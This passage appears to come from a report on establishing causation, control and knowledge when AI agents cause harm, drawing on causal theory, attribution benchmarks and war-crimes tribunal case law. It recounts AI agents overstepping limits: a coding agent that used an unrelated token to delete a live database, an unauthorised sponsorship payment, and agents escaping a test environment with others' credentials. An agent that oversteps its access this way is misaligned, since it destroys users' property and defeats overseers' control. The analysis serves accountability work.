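| 02:10 | The agent pays the first fraudster | Trace, bank records | Only this payment |
| 02:25 | The fraud filter raises an alert, and nobody pauses the agent | Alert log | All the later payments |

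The answers in the last column are guesses until someone tests them.

Damage often appears long after the error that led to it. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe *SIRCA*, a method for finding where an agent's errors began. In their example, an agent assumes a setting is 40 without opening the configuration file, uses that number in later calculations and gives the user a wrong result. The user replies that the value in the file is 42. The wrong result is a symptom of the earlier unchecked assumption. In the refund case, the agent's error began at 22:04, four hours before any money moved.

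### Where the but-for test fails

According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), the but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

The but-for test can identify more than one cause of the same harm. Suppose the integrator had switched off a fraud check and the shop had switched off the payment limit, and either safeguard alone would have stopped the payments. If either company had left its safeguard on, the money would have been safe, so both decisions are causes. Each company's decision remains a cause even if the other's safeguard should have worked.

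The but-for test runs into trouble when each fault would have been enough by itself to cause the harm, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose large payments wait for a person's approval only if the integrator's software has the approval step on and the shop's account names an approver. An update from the integrator turned the step off, and the shop had removed its approver from the account when he left the company. If only one company had avoided its mistake, the other's mistake would still have let the payments through. The but-for test therefore counts neither mistake as a cause, although together they clearly caused the payments to go through without approval.

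Preemption occurs when one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Likewise, an AI agent might pay a false claim at 02:10 when a second run, due at 03:00, would have paid it anyway.

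The test identifies too many causes when it is applied to omissions. The loss would have been smaller if the shop's night supervisor had paused the agent after the alert, if the developer's chief executive had telephoned the shop, or if a cleaner had pulled out the plug. The supervisor's inaction stands out only because pausing the agent was part of the supervisor's job, so an investigator has to know who had a duty to act before deciding which omissions to examine. Omissions are also easy to overlook because a trace doesn't record what nobody did. Jiang and colleagues' method addresses this by adding necessary actions that the agent failed to take to its list of possible causes.

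### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" that handles overdetermination and preemption. It keeps the but-for idea but lets the investigator apply it under changed circumstances. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Build a model.** List the events that might matter and write a rule for how each depends on the others. In the approval example, the rule is that a large payment goes through if the approval step is off, or there is no approver, or both.
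2. **Check the facts.** The suspected cause and the harm must both have happened.
3. **Look for circumstances in which the suspected cause decides the outcome.** Imagine that the shop had kept its approver. The payments now go through with the integrator's step off and stop with it on.
4. **Check that the imagined change is not producing the result.** With the suspected cause as it was, the harm must still occur under the imagined change, even if the events linking the two stay as they really were.
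5. **Remove anything unnecessary.** If switching off the approval step was a cause, then "switching off the approval step and sneezing" is not.

The integrator's update passes, and the same argument with the companies swapped shows that the shop's deletion of its approver passes too. Billy's throw fails at the fourth step. His rock did not in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while imagining that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives whether or not Billy throws. His throw seems to decide whether the bottle breaks only if we let that fact change.

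This result depends on the model. If the list of events includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, nothing distinguishes Billy from Suzy, and the definition makes both causes. The investigator has to include whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, an expert whose model of the refund case leaves out the developer's safety training cannot find that the training was a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. This helps a court only if each side's expert discloses the list of events and the rules connecting them.

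### Degree of responsibility

Under this definition something either is a cause or is not, which is too crude for some purposes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore add a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the factor to become decisive. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. One voter changing sides would not alter the result. But if five voters had switched to Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of Mr B's six remaining supporters could have reversed it by switching too. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5 to begin with, k would be 0 and each of Mr B's six supporters would score 1.

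In the approval example, each company scores 1/2 because one other thing has to change before its mistake becomes decisive. In the case where the two companies switched off separate safeguards, each scores 1 because either safeguard would have stopped the payments.

A court could not use these scores to divide damages, because they don't always add up to 1. The eleven voters' scores add up to almost 2 and the six voters' to 6. A score can also fall for reasons that seem irrelevant to fault. Suzy alone broke the bottle, but she scores only 1/2 because Billy was ready to break it too.

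The scores also do not measure blame. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets scores 1 for the prisoner's death and the others score 0, but it would be odd to blame him more than the rest. They define the degree of blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what that person knew, which is 1/10 for each marksman. They add that what someone should have known may matter more in law. A doctor whose prescription kills a patient can score 1 for the death but not be to blame if the doctor could not have known that the drug was dangerous for that patient. This measure of blame still leaves out intentions and what else the person could have done.

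According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the responsibility score roughly matches how people allocate responsibility in experiments. The score is still best used only for the causal part of a finding. Hu and colleagues do this in their proposal for AI agents, which assigns a party that contributed to a harm a share of responsibility only if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

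### Replaying the run

An investigator can sometimes test what software would have done under different conditions, whereas with people they can only argue about it. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the run continue in a sealed environment.

A single replay is weak evidence of what caused the harm because an agent may behave differently each time. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word or word fragment, usually at random, with more likely options picked more often. Operators can make it always pick the most likely option, but its output can still vary. A server that handles several requests together may add up numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the model's pick when two options are almost equally likely. Websites and prices also change between runs.

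Du and Chen got exactly repeatable replays by fixing the model, tools and random settings and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Few commercial services allow this. On other services, the investigator repeats the replay many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that has the same model redo one step repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Hu and colleagues similarly define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm with its decisions minus the probability without them.

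Suppose the refund agent pays fraudsters in 80 of 100 replays with nothing changed, and in 4 of 100 with the approval step on. Then at most 4 of the 80 harmful runs would have been harmful even with the step on, so at least 95% of them depended on its absence, apart from sampling error. If 60 of 100 replays were harmful with the step on, that minimum would be 25%. These percentages apply to the actual night only if it was a typical run.

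The replays with nothing changed are essential because they show how often the agent succeeds by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step the full causal score if at least one corrected version of it turns failure into success. When outcomes vary, that rule can blame a step that didn't cause the failure. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, even if the corrections do nothing. Where no program can rerun a step, CausalFlow predicts the result instead, which is weaker evidence than a real rerun.

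Replay also requires the original model. After the Hugging Face intrusion, only OpenAI could have replayed its internal model, so no outsider could have tested whether stronger safeguards would have contained the agents. Investigators also have to reconstruct the agent's environment, including the fraudsters' e-mails, and a small difference there can change what the agent does.

### Automated attribution

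Replaying every step of a long trace is expensive, so researchers have tried to build software that picks out the important ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a program has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

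Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled disagreements by discussion. The correct answers are therefore expert opinions about what would have happened, not the results of replays.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o, then a leading model, find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for naming the step was right in 14.2%. For logs of more than about 90 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell almost to zero. An agent may act many times in one run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Naming the agent is therefore easier, because a program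 can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Results have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on Who&When as a whole. Its method maps how each step used information from earlier ones before choosing a culprit. It named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on a language model's internal signals as the model read each trace. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked steps using only the words and word fragments in them.

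Some of these researchers also used two other benchmarks, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant. Researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, so their locations are known, while the failures in TraceElephant arose naturally. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found the exact step.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro (planted errors) | TraceElephant (natural failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
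| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 14.2% | – | – |
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% | 80.3% | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% on short traces, 33.3% on long ones | 91.4% | 35.7% and 27.0%, for two agent systems |
| Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% | 27.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different selections of cases and training, but the gap between planted and natural errors is too large to ignore. Part of the gap arises because the planted errors are in short traces, where random guessing finds the right step about a quarter of the time. Duan and colleagues' simple word-matching also worked well, which suggests that planted errors leave telltale wording that a program can learn. The figures for natural failures are therefore a better guide to what to expect in a real investigation.

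Jiang and colleagues ran their method with five recent models and found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate on the short traces, at 51.6%, but was less accurate than Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on the long ones.

Courts should not accept these programs' answers as proof of cause. The programs are more useful for drawing up a shortlist of steps to examine. For one of the two agent systems in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' top five steps included the labelled step in 78% of cases, and an investigator can realistically replay five steps.

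### Audita and CulpaBench

Programs that name one culprit will also go wrong whenever a harm has several causes or none. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When traces an agent with a duty to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, but the label blames someone else. Their system Audita, whose signed record was described in the step on securing records, is meant to handle such cases. After someone defines the harm precisely, such as a robot coming too close to a worker, it proceeds as follows:

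1. It follows the signed messages back from the harm to every command that might have contributed, and adds an entry for each required action that nobody took.
2. It drops commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption.
3. It scores the remaining candidates for degree of responsibility, using a later version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.
4. It replays the incident without each supposed cause, and withdraws the finding if the risk of harm does not fall by a margin set in advance.
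5. For each party, it reports separately whether there was a duty, whether the party breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was.

Du and Chen built CulpaBench to test Audita. It contains more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a robot-run facility, with causal patterns taken from 42 public reports of robot accidents. The table shows the average error for each pattern. The error is the total gap between the reported and correct responsibility scores, so zero is perfect.

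| Pattern | Audita | Language model reading the whole log | Changing one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each enough alone | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two commands, one of which never took effect | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Instruction passed along a chain | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two patterns contain identical messages. Only the physical record shows whether the second command took effect, so no method based on messages alone can get both patterns right. Similarly, an investigator of the refund case would need the bank's records as well as the agent's trace.

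Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but language models produced a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Giving a chatbot a trace and asking who was responsible therefore risks blaming someone who was not at fault.

Audita's perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the simulated world can be replayed exactly, every duty is written down in advance, and the correct answers rest on the same theory of responsibility as the method. When real language models solved school mathematics problems, Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. But the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, came fairly close at 0.223 and did better than Audita when the agents used the weakest model. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, Audita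 identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly less often than the judges. The number of calculations also doubles with each added candidate, and at about eight candidates an exact answer takes more than a second.

Audita's findings of fault depend heavily on which duties someone has registered. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding about fault changed in about 70% of cases. They also had a malicious agent follow the rule "if the victim's message is present, issue the harmful command; otherwise behave". This made the victim's innocent message a but-for cause of the harm. In all 600 trials of this and a related attack, Audita assigned the victim the full causal score but did not find the victim at fault, because the victim had breached no duty.

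Du and Chen prove that an auditor, human or machine, who judges conduct from the record alone cannot both clear everyone who followed their duties (soundness) and catch everyone whose wrong output caused the harm (completeness). This limit applies when parties who follow the rules sometimes make honest mistakes. For example, an agent may carry out every required check and still reach a wrong answer that causes a loss. A sound test must clear that agent, but a complete test must catch it. An auditor could identify such a mistake only by working out the right answer independently, which means redoing the agent's task.

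In the refund case, the agent may have checked each receipt exactly as its instructions required and still accepted a convincing forgery. The trace could show that the agent followed its instructions, but not that the receipt was false. To find that out, the investigator would have to ask the warehouse whether the goods ever came back.

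## Establishing who had control over the system

Proving causation usually leaves a long list of parties, including some that could have done nothing about the harm. Establishing who had control removes those parties from the list. The tribunals worked out what counts as proof of control in cases where the official chain of command differed from the real one.

### Effective control in the tribunals

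In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Serb detainees in a prison camp near Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards murdered and tortured some of them. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp without clear formal authority. He argued that only superiors with formal authority or equivalent powers could answer for their subordinates' crimes. *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (ICTY, 2001), the Yugoslavia tribunal's own summary, reports that the appeal judges disagreed. They held that a superior has effective control if he has the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and that the evidence of Mucić's actual powers was enough to convict him.

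His co-accused Zejnil Delalić had coordinated the Muslim and Croat forces in the area and later commanded a larger army formation. The trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command over the camp and its guards. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that influence should be enough. The appeal judges accepted that control can pass through intermediaries, but they upheld the acquittal. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the archive of IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, reproduces their reasoning that customary law did not support convicting a superior who had "substantial influence" but could neither prevent the crimes nor punish them.

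Under the judgment, a guard with no authority to release prisoners is also not guilty of unlawfully confining them merely because he did not let them out. A junior employee of the refund shop who could watch the payments but had no authority to pause the agent is in a similar position.

In 2004, the appeal judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, held that the signs of control are a matter of evidence more than of law. Courts therefore have no fixed checklist. Judges commonly ask whether troops obeyed the accused's orders and reported to him, and whether he could discipline them and appoint and remove their officers. Each sign counts only as far as it helps to show that he could prevent crimes, punish them or start proceedings against those responsible.

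### A unit that was subordinate on paper

Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps. In August 1993 the army formally created the El Mujahedin detachment, which included many foreign Muslim volunteers, and the trial judges found that it came under his authority. That October its members abducted five civilians, mistreated them in a camp at Orašac and murdered one of them, Dragan Popović. The trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović in 2006 of failing to prevent these crimes.

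The appeal judges reversed that conviction in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008). They did not decide whether Hadžihasanović had formal authority over the detachment, because even when a commander has formal authority, the prosecution must prove effective control and the commander does not have to prove that he lacked control.

Prosecutors relied on three orders that placed the detachment under other units. The detachment refused to obey the August order. It carried out the September order, but the judges described that order as an attempt to exercise control, not proof of having it. It also carried out the December order, but by then Hadžihasanović had left the corps. The detachment had fought alongside the corps since 1992, and even the trial judges had called the earlier relationship cooperation. Neither the September order nor the joint operations that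 followed showed that the relationship had gone beyond that.

Some evidence suggested that the corps controlled the detachment. In October, another commander asked Hadžihasanović for permission to use the detachment because its representatives had said they needed an order from the corps. But officers generally had to send negotiators to find out whether the detachment would fight. A brigade commander testified that the detachment ignored the agreed plan during one operation, and that as a result 16 of his own soldiers were killed and 78 wounded in a day. The detachment sometimes left the battlefield without reporting, and the corps did not know who its members were. It also abducted civilians against the corps's directives. According to a tribunal press release, the judges described the relationship as "close to overt hostility", since the corps could have controlled the detachment only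 by attacking it (ICTY).

The trial judges had stressed that nothing forced the corps to use the detachment, and that commanders who benefited from it had accepted the consequences. The appeal judges thought this might create some form of responsibility but did not prove control. They upheld Hadžihasanović's conviction over the mistreatment of detainees at the Zenica Music School, where the perpetrators belonged to one of his ordinary brigades. Control over one unit does not prove control over another, and an investigator should be equally careful about inferring a company's control over one agent from its control over the rest.

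### Five powers over an AI system

The table lists five powers that together do most of the work of command, and the records that would prove each one.

| Power | Nearest military sign | Who may have it | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set instructions | Orders that troops obey | Developer, through training; integrator, through standing instructions; deployer, through its own rules; user, through the request | Dated copies of the instructions, and earlier traces showing whether the agent followed them |
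| Grant permissions | Assigning a unit to an operation | Integrator, by choosing the tools; deployer or user, by supplying credentials; host, by deciding what each credential allows | Permissions history, and the record of who created the credential and with what limits |
| See the run | Reporting lines | User, on screen; integrator and deployer, in their logs; developer, if the model runs on its service; host, for requests that reach its machines | Monitoring settings, and a log of who opened the records and when |
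| Stop the run | Discipline | User, with a stop button; deployer, by revoking credentials; integrator or developer, by suspending an account; host, by refusing requests | Logs of earlier stops, including how long each took |
| Change the model | Appointing and removing officers | Developer, by retraining or withdrawing it; integrator, by choosing another; deployer or user, if the product offers a choice | Release records, settings history and the supply contract |

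Several parties may hold the same power at once, just as a soldier may have several superiors. Different companies may also host the agent's model and the database it is working on, so an investigator should find out what each could do.

A contract giving a company the right to suspend an agent shows formal authority, but not necessarily actual control. The best proof of control is that the company has used this power before and it worked. Similarly, the 28 August order seemed to show command over the detachment until someone asked whether the detachment had obeyed it.

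Being able to intervene quickly matters more with AI than with soldiers. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would cut off its models from Cursor, an AI coding tool whose maker SpaceX had just bought, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). A developer can therefore have decisive power over an integrator. But OpenAI gave about eleven weeks' notice, and even the power to suspend an account instantly can't prevent harm if nobody notices the danger in time. When an agent acts within seconds, a stop button gives its user very little control, so limits set in advance matter most.

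The comparison with tribunals is weakest on punishment, because punishing an AI system achieves nothing useful. The punishment half of the Čelebići test therefore has no direct counterpart. The closest equivalent is the ability to correct the system so that it does not repeat the harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, PocketOS lost its main database on 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

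The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened about 30 hours after the deletion:

1. The agent found that its login details did not match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
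3. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
4. The database and its backups on that volume disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. He blamed Cursor and Railway, and deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later article.

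Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the interface the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. It also recovered the database from separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a remaining three-month gap, which may reflect Crane's position before the recovery. The same article reports that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement.

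The four companies held different powers:

| Party | What it could have done | Would that have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway (host) | Delayed deletions through every interface; made narrower tokens easier to choose | The delay would have made the deletion reversible |
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | Kept the token where the agent could not reach it; kept a recent backup elsewhere | Without the token, this deletion would have failed; a recent backup would have saved most of the data |
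| Cursor (integrator) | Blocked the command, or required a person to approve it | Yes, if the safeguard recognised the danger and the person refused |
| Anthropic (developer) | Trained the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step | Perhaps, but training reduces the chance of such an error without ruling it out |

The case for control is strongest against Railway, because it already used the safeguard on its dashboard and extended it within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* interprets Railway's post as an apparent admission of some culpability. In American federal courts, claimants cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but judges may admit it to prove control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes those points.

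Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could restrict a token. Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit one to a single project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the restrictions he lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete that system's database. Railway's set-up page and access rules, as they stood when PocketOS created the token, would show how far PocketOS could have restricted it.

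Cursor's position depends on whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, which Crane does not say. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails against commands that could "alter or destroy production environments". A company that advertises such a safeguard will struggle to argue that it had no control over such commands. If PocketOS had switched the safeguard off, however, much of that control had passed to PocketOS. The agent's settings history and Cursor's approval log would show whether PocketOS had done so.

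Anthropic had the least control over this run. It could shape how the model usually behaved, but it had not chosen the token, the database or the approval settings. Replaying the task many times with the same model and a dummy database would show how often the model deletes the volume and whether different instructions prevent the deletion.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed rules it said it had broken. This "confession" is weaker evidence than the word suggests, because a language model can compose a plausible explanation after the event without reporting what produced its behaviour. Also, one rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but the agent had not used git to delete the volume. An investigator should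 get the full text of the rules before concluding that the agent disobeyed them.

### Agents that ignore instructions

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the PocketOS case does not fit this pattern well, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given. This is technically true, since the token worked. But PocketOS had not given the agent the token for this task, and leaving it where the agent could find it was not the same as granting access.

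A company that denies having had control over a disobedient agent usually can't rely on a comparison with the El Mujahedin detachment. The detachment had its own fighters, weapons and camp, while an AI agent depends on computers and credentials that people can withdraw. Evidence of disobedience weakens the claim that a party controlled the agent through instructions, but not the claim that it could have limited the agent's access.

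The defence is stronger if the agent got access that the party had never granted and could not have blocked. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used other people's credentials, so OpenAI could not revoke them directly. But OpenAI still controlled the test environment that the agents escaped from, and it could have switched the agents off.

One act of disobedience does not prove a lack of control. Prosecutors in Hadžihasanović's case argued, reasonably, that effective control does not mean complete control over everything subordinates do. If an agent follows a rule in 98 of 100 replays, whoever wrote the rule has considerable power over the agent. But a two per cent failure rate may be too high for an irreversible act, and the investigator should then ask who could have added a barrier that did not depend on the agent following the rule.

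If unreliable behaviour excused deployers, they would have a reason to choose unreliable agents. The trial judges pointed out that nobody had forced the corps to use the detachment. That did not prove effective control, but it is a good argument for negligence, because a company can be careless in deploying an agent it knows it cannot control.

### Open weights, new versions and new owners

The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch, stop or update the copies on other people's computers. A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer some influence, but not control in the Čelebići sense. The operator of each copy usually holds most of the five powers, and a cloud host may be able to cut off the machine it runs on.

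The developer had control before the release, when it chose how to train, test and safeguard the model and whether to publish it, so an investigator should look for records up to the release date. If the developer also runs the model as a paid service, it keeps control over the copies on that service. Findings about control can therefore differ between two copies of the same model, depending on where each one ran.

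Control can also change when the model is updated, so it matters who could select, test or withdraw the version running when the harm occurred. If the integrator replaced the model overnight without telling the shop, the shop may have kept control over payments but lost any real chance to test the agent. The settings history would show whether the shop had locked the agent to one version or accepted automatic updates.

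Tribunals have considered whether a new commander is liable for crimes committed under his predecessor. Amir Kubura, Hadžihasanović's co-accused, faced charges over crimes that soldiers of his brigade had committed in January 1993, before he took command that April. In July 2003 the appeal judges ruled, by three votes to two, that a superior is not liable for crimes committed before he took command, even if he later learns of them and punishes nobody. The dissenters thought this left a gap, because the new commander may be the only person still able to punish the culprits. Judges in later cases have also questioned the ruling.

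For AI companies, the rule is a fair guide to new executives' responsibility but not to the company's liabilities. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) dates SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, to 14 August 2026, almost four months after the PocketOS deletion. SpaceX's managers therefore could not have used its ownership of Cursor to prevent the deletion. Anysphere would still normally be liable for its own earlier conduct, because a company keeps its liabilities when its shares are sold. A buyer that purchases only a company's assets often does not take on its liabilities, so an investigator needs the purchase agreement as well as the date.

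### The autonomy a user knowingly grants

In June 2026, Yao proposed a way to divide legal responsibility between users and the companies that supply their agents. A court would examine the harmful step in the log and ask four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
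4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without asking for confirmation?

If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao applies a test from the law on independent contractors. People who hire a contractor for a result and leave the method to the contractor are generally not liable for the method. Under this test, a user would be at fault for the agent's method only if the user had controlled it or knowingly approved it. Otherwise, responsibility should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent dangerous abilities without suitable limits. If the agent had replaced the user's goal with another, the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

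In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised the goal but not the payment, so the agent should have asked him first. If he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make payments, he would be partly at fault. Yao treats the operator in the matplotlib incident the same way, and adds that the operator would be more at fault if they had ignored warning signs.

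The four questions give a fairly clear result for PocketOS. The agent had a legitimate task and deleted the volume while trying to get past an obstacle to it. The token technically permitted the deletion, but the step was irreversible and nobody confirmed it. Yao's test therefore points mainly to the companies that could have required confirmation. PocketOS's share of the responsibility would grow if it had knowingly turned off approvals, but not simply because its staff had not understood what the token permitted.

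One objection is that users often cannot judge what access they are granting. Even Crane, who runs a software company, did not know what his token could do, and an ordinary customer who clicks "allow" on an agent's request to manage files will know much less. Yao partly anticipates this by requiring that any waiver of safeguards be informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, and that the user have a meaningful way to review what the agent plans to do. Even an informed waiver would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish invented accusations about other people without further checks. But Yao concedes that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, and that nobody has yet tested the proposal in experiments or against court decisions.

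The objection is therefore stronger against broad grants of permission than narrow ones. In the refund case, the manager who raised the payment limit from £50 to £500 could understand the decision, because the screen showed an amount. The employee who told the agent to clear the backlog overnight did not knowingly authorise it to accept e-mails as proof of returned goods. A court should consider how the permission screen looked that day, what the default was, and what a reasonable person in that job would have understood from the screen, because users would otherwise gain by not reading the warnings.

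Yao's contractor test may assign less responsibility to a user who gives vague instructions and never checks the agent than to a careful user who supervises each step, because the careless user has less control over the agent's methods. Effective control avoids this problem because it depends on what a superior could have done, whether or not he did it. Courts that adopt Yao's test should also ask whether the user had a workable means of limiting or stopping the agent and chose not to use it.

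## Proving what each party knew

A company that could have stopped an AI system may say it didn't know anything was wrong. That doesn't matter under strict liability, but in most criminal cases and some civil ones, the investigator has to show what the company knew or should have found out.

### Levels of knowledge

International criminal law has several standards of knowledge. The table applies them by analogy to the head of product at the integrator that built the refund agent.

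| Standard | Where it applies | What the prosecutor must prove | Evidence that would meet it in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | All the tribunals | The superior knew of the crimes | Her message that night discussing the false refunds |
| Reason to know | Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | The superior had information that called for an inquiry | An earlier complaint in her inbox from another shop whose agent had accepted e-mails as proof of returns |
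| Should have known | International Criminal Court, for military commanders | A commander who took proper care would have found out | No complaint, but proof that competitors routinely tested for this trick and she never ordered a test |
| Conscious disregard | International Criminal Court, for civilian superiors | Information clearly indicated the crimes, and the superior chose to ignore it | Her reply to a detailed report of false refunds in progress, telling staff to leave it until after the product launch |

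The appeal judges in the Čelebići prison camp case settled the meaning of "reason to know" in 2001. The information must have been available to the superior, but he need not have read it, and it can be general. A commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent, or that they drink before missions, may have reason to know. A commander with no such information is not guilty merely because he failed to look for it. Trial judges in the Blaškić case had held that ignorance was no defence if it came from negligence, but the appeal judges rejected that view in 2004.

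Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets different tests for military and civilian superiors. According to Galand and colleagues, military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about their troops' crimes. In 2009, the judges who confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read this as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even if they have received no warning. His case never fully tested that reading, because the trial judges found that he actually knew and the appeal judges acquitted him on other grounds.

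Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. This is harder to prove than the standard for military commanders. To prove conscious disregard, the prosecutor must show that the superior was aware of the information and decided to ignore it, and a vague rumour is not enough. A minister who never asked questions may therefore escape conviction when a general would not. The usual justification is that an army is inherently dangerous and that a general has much more power over soldiers than a civilian manager has over staff.

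For fines, damages and regulators' orders against a company, "should have known" is the better standard, even though a company is a civilian organisation. The stricter civilian test is sensible for sending an executive to prison, but a company designs its own reporting lines, and under that test it would gain by making sure that bad news never reached the top. The case for "should have known" is especially strong when a developer runs agents that it knows can hack, with some safeguards reduced, because its position is then more like a general's than a minister's. Hawley and Murphy's bill would use the words "should have known" for developers.

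It can also be hard to prove what a company knew, because several employees may each know only part of the story. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but they disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. It approved an instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge to establish an intent to deceive. An investigator should therefore look for one person who knew enough to see the danger.

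### How tribunals infer knowledge

Superiors rarely admit in writing that they knew of a crime, and high rank alone is not enough to prove that they did, so judges rely on other evidence. The Case Matrix Network, which published Galand and colleagues' handbook, has compiled a digest of this evidence. It includes reports that the accused received, the number and frequency of the crimes, how widely people knew of them, and how close the accused was to the place and the perpetrators.

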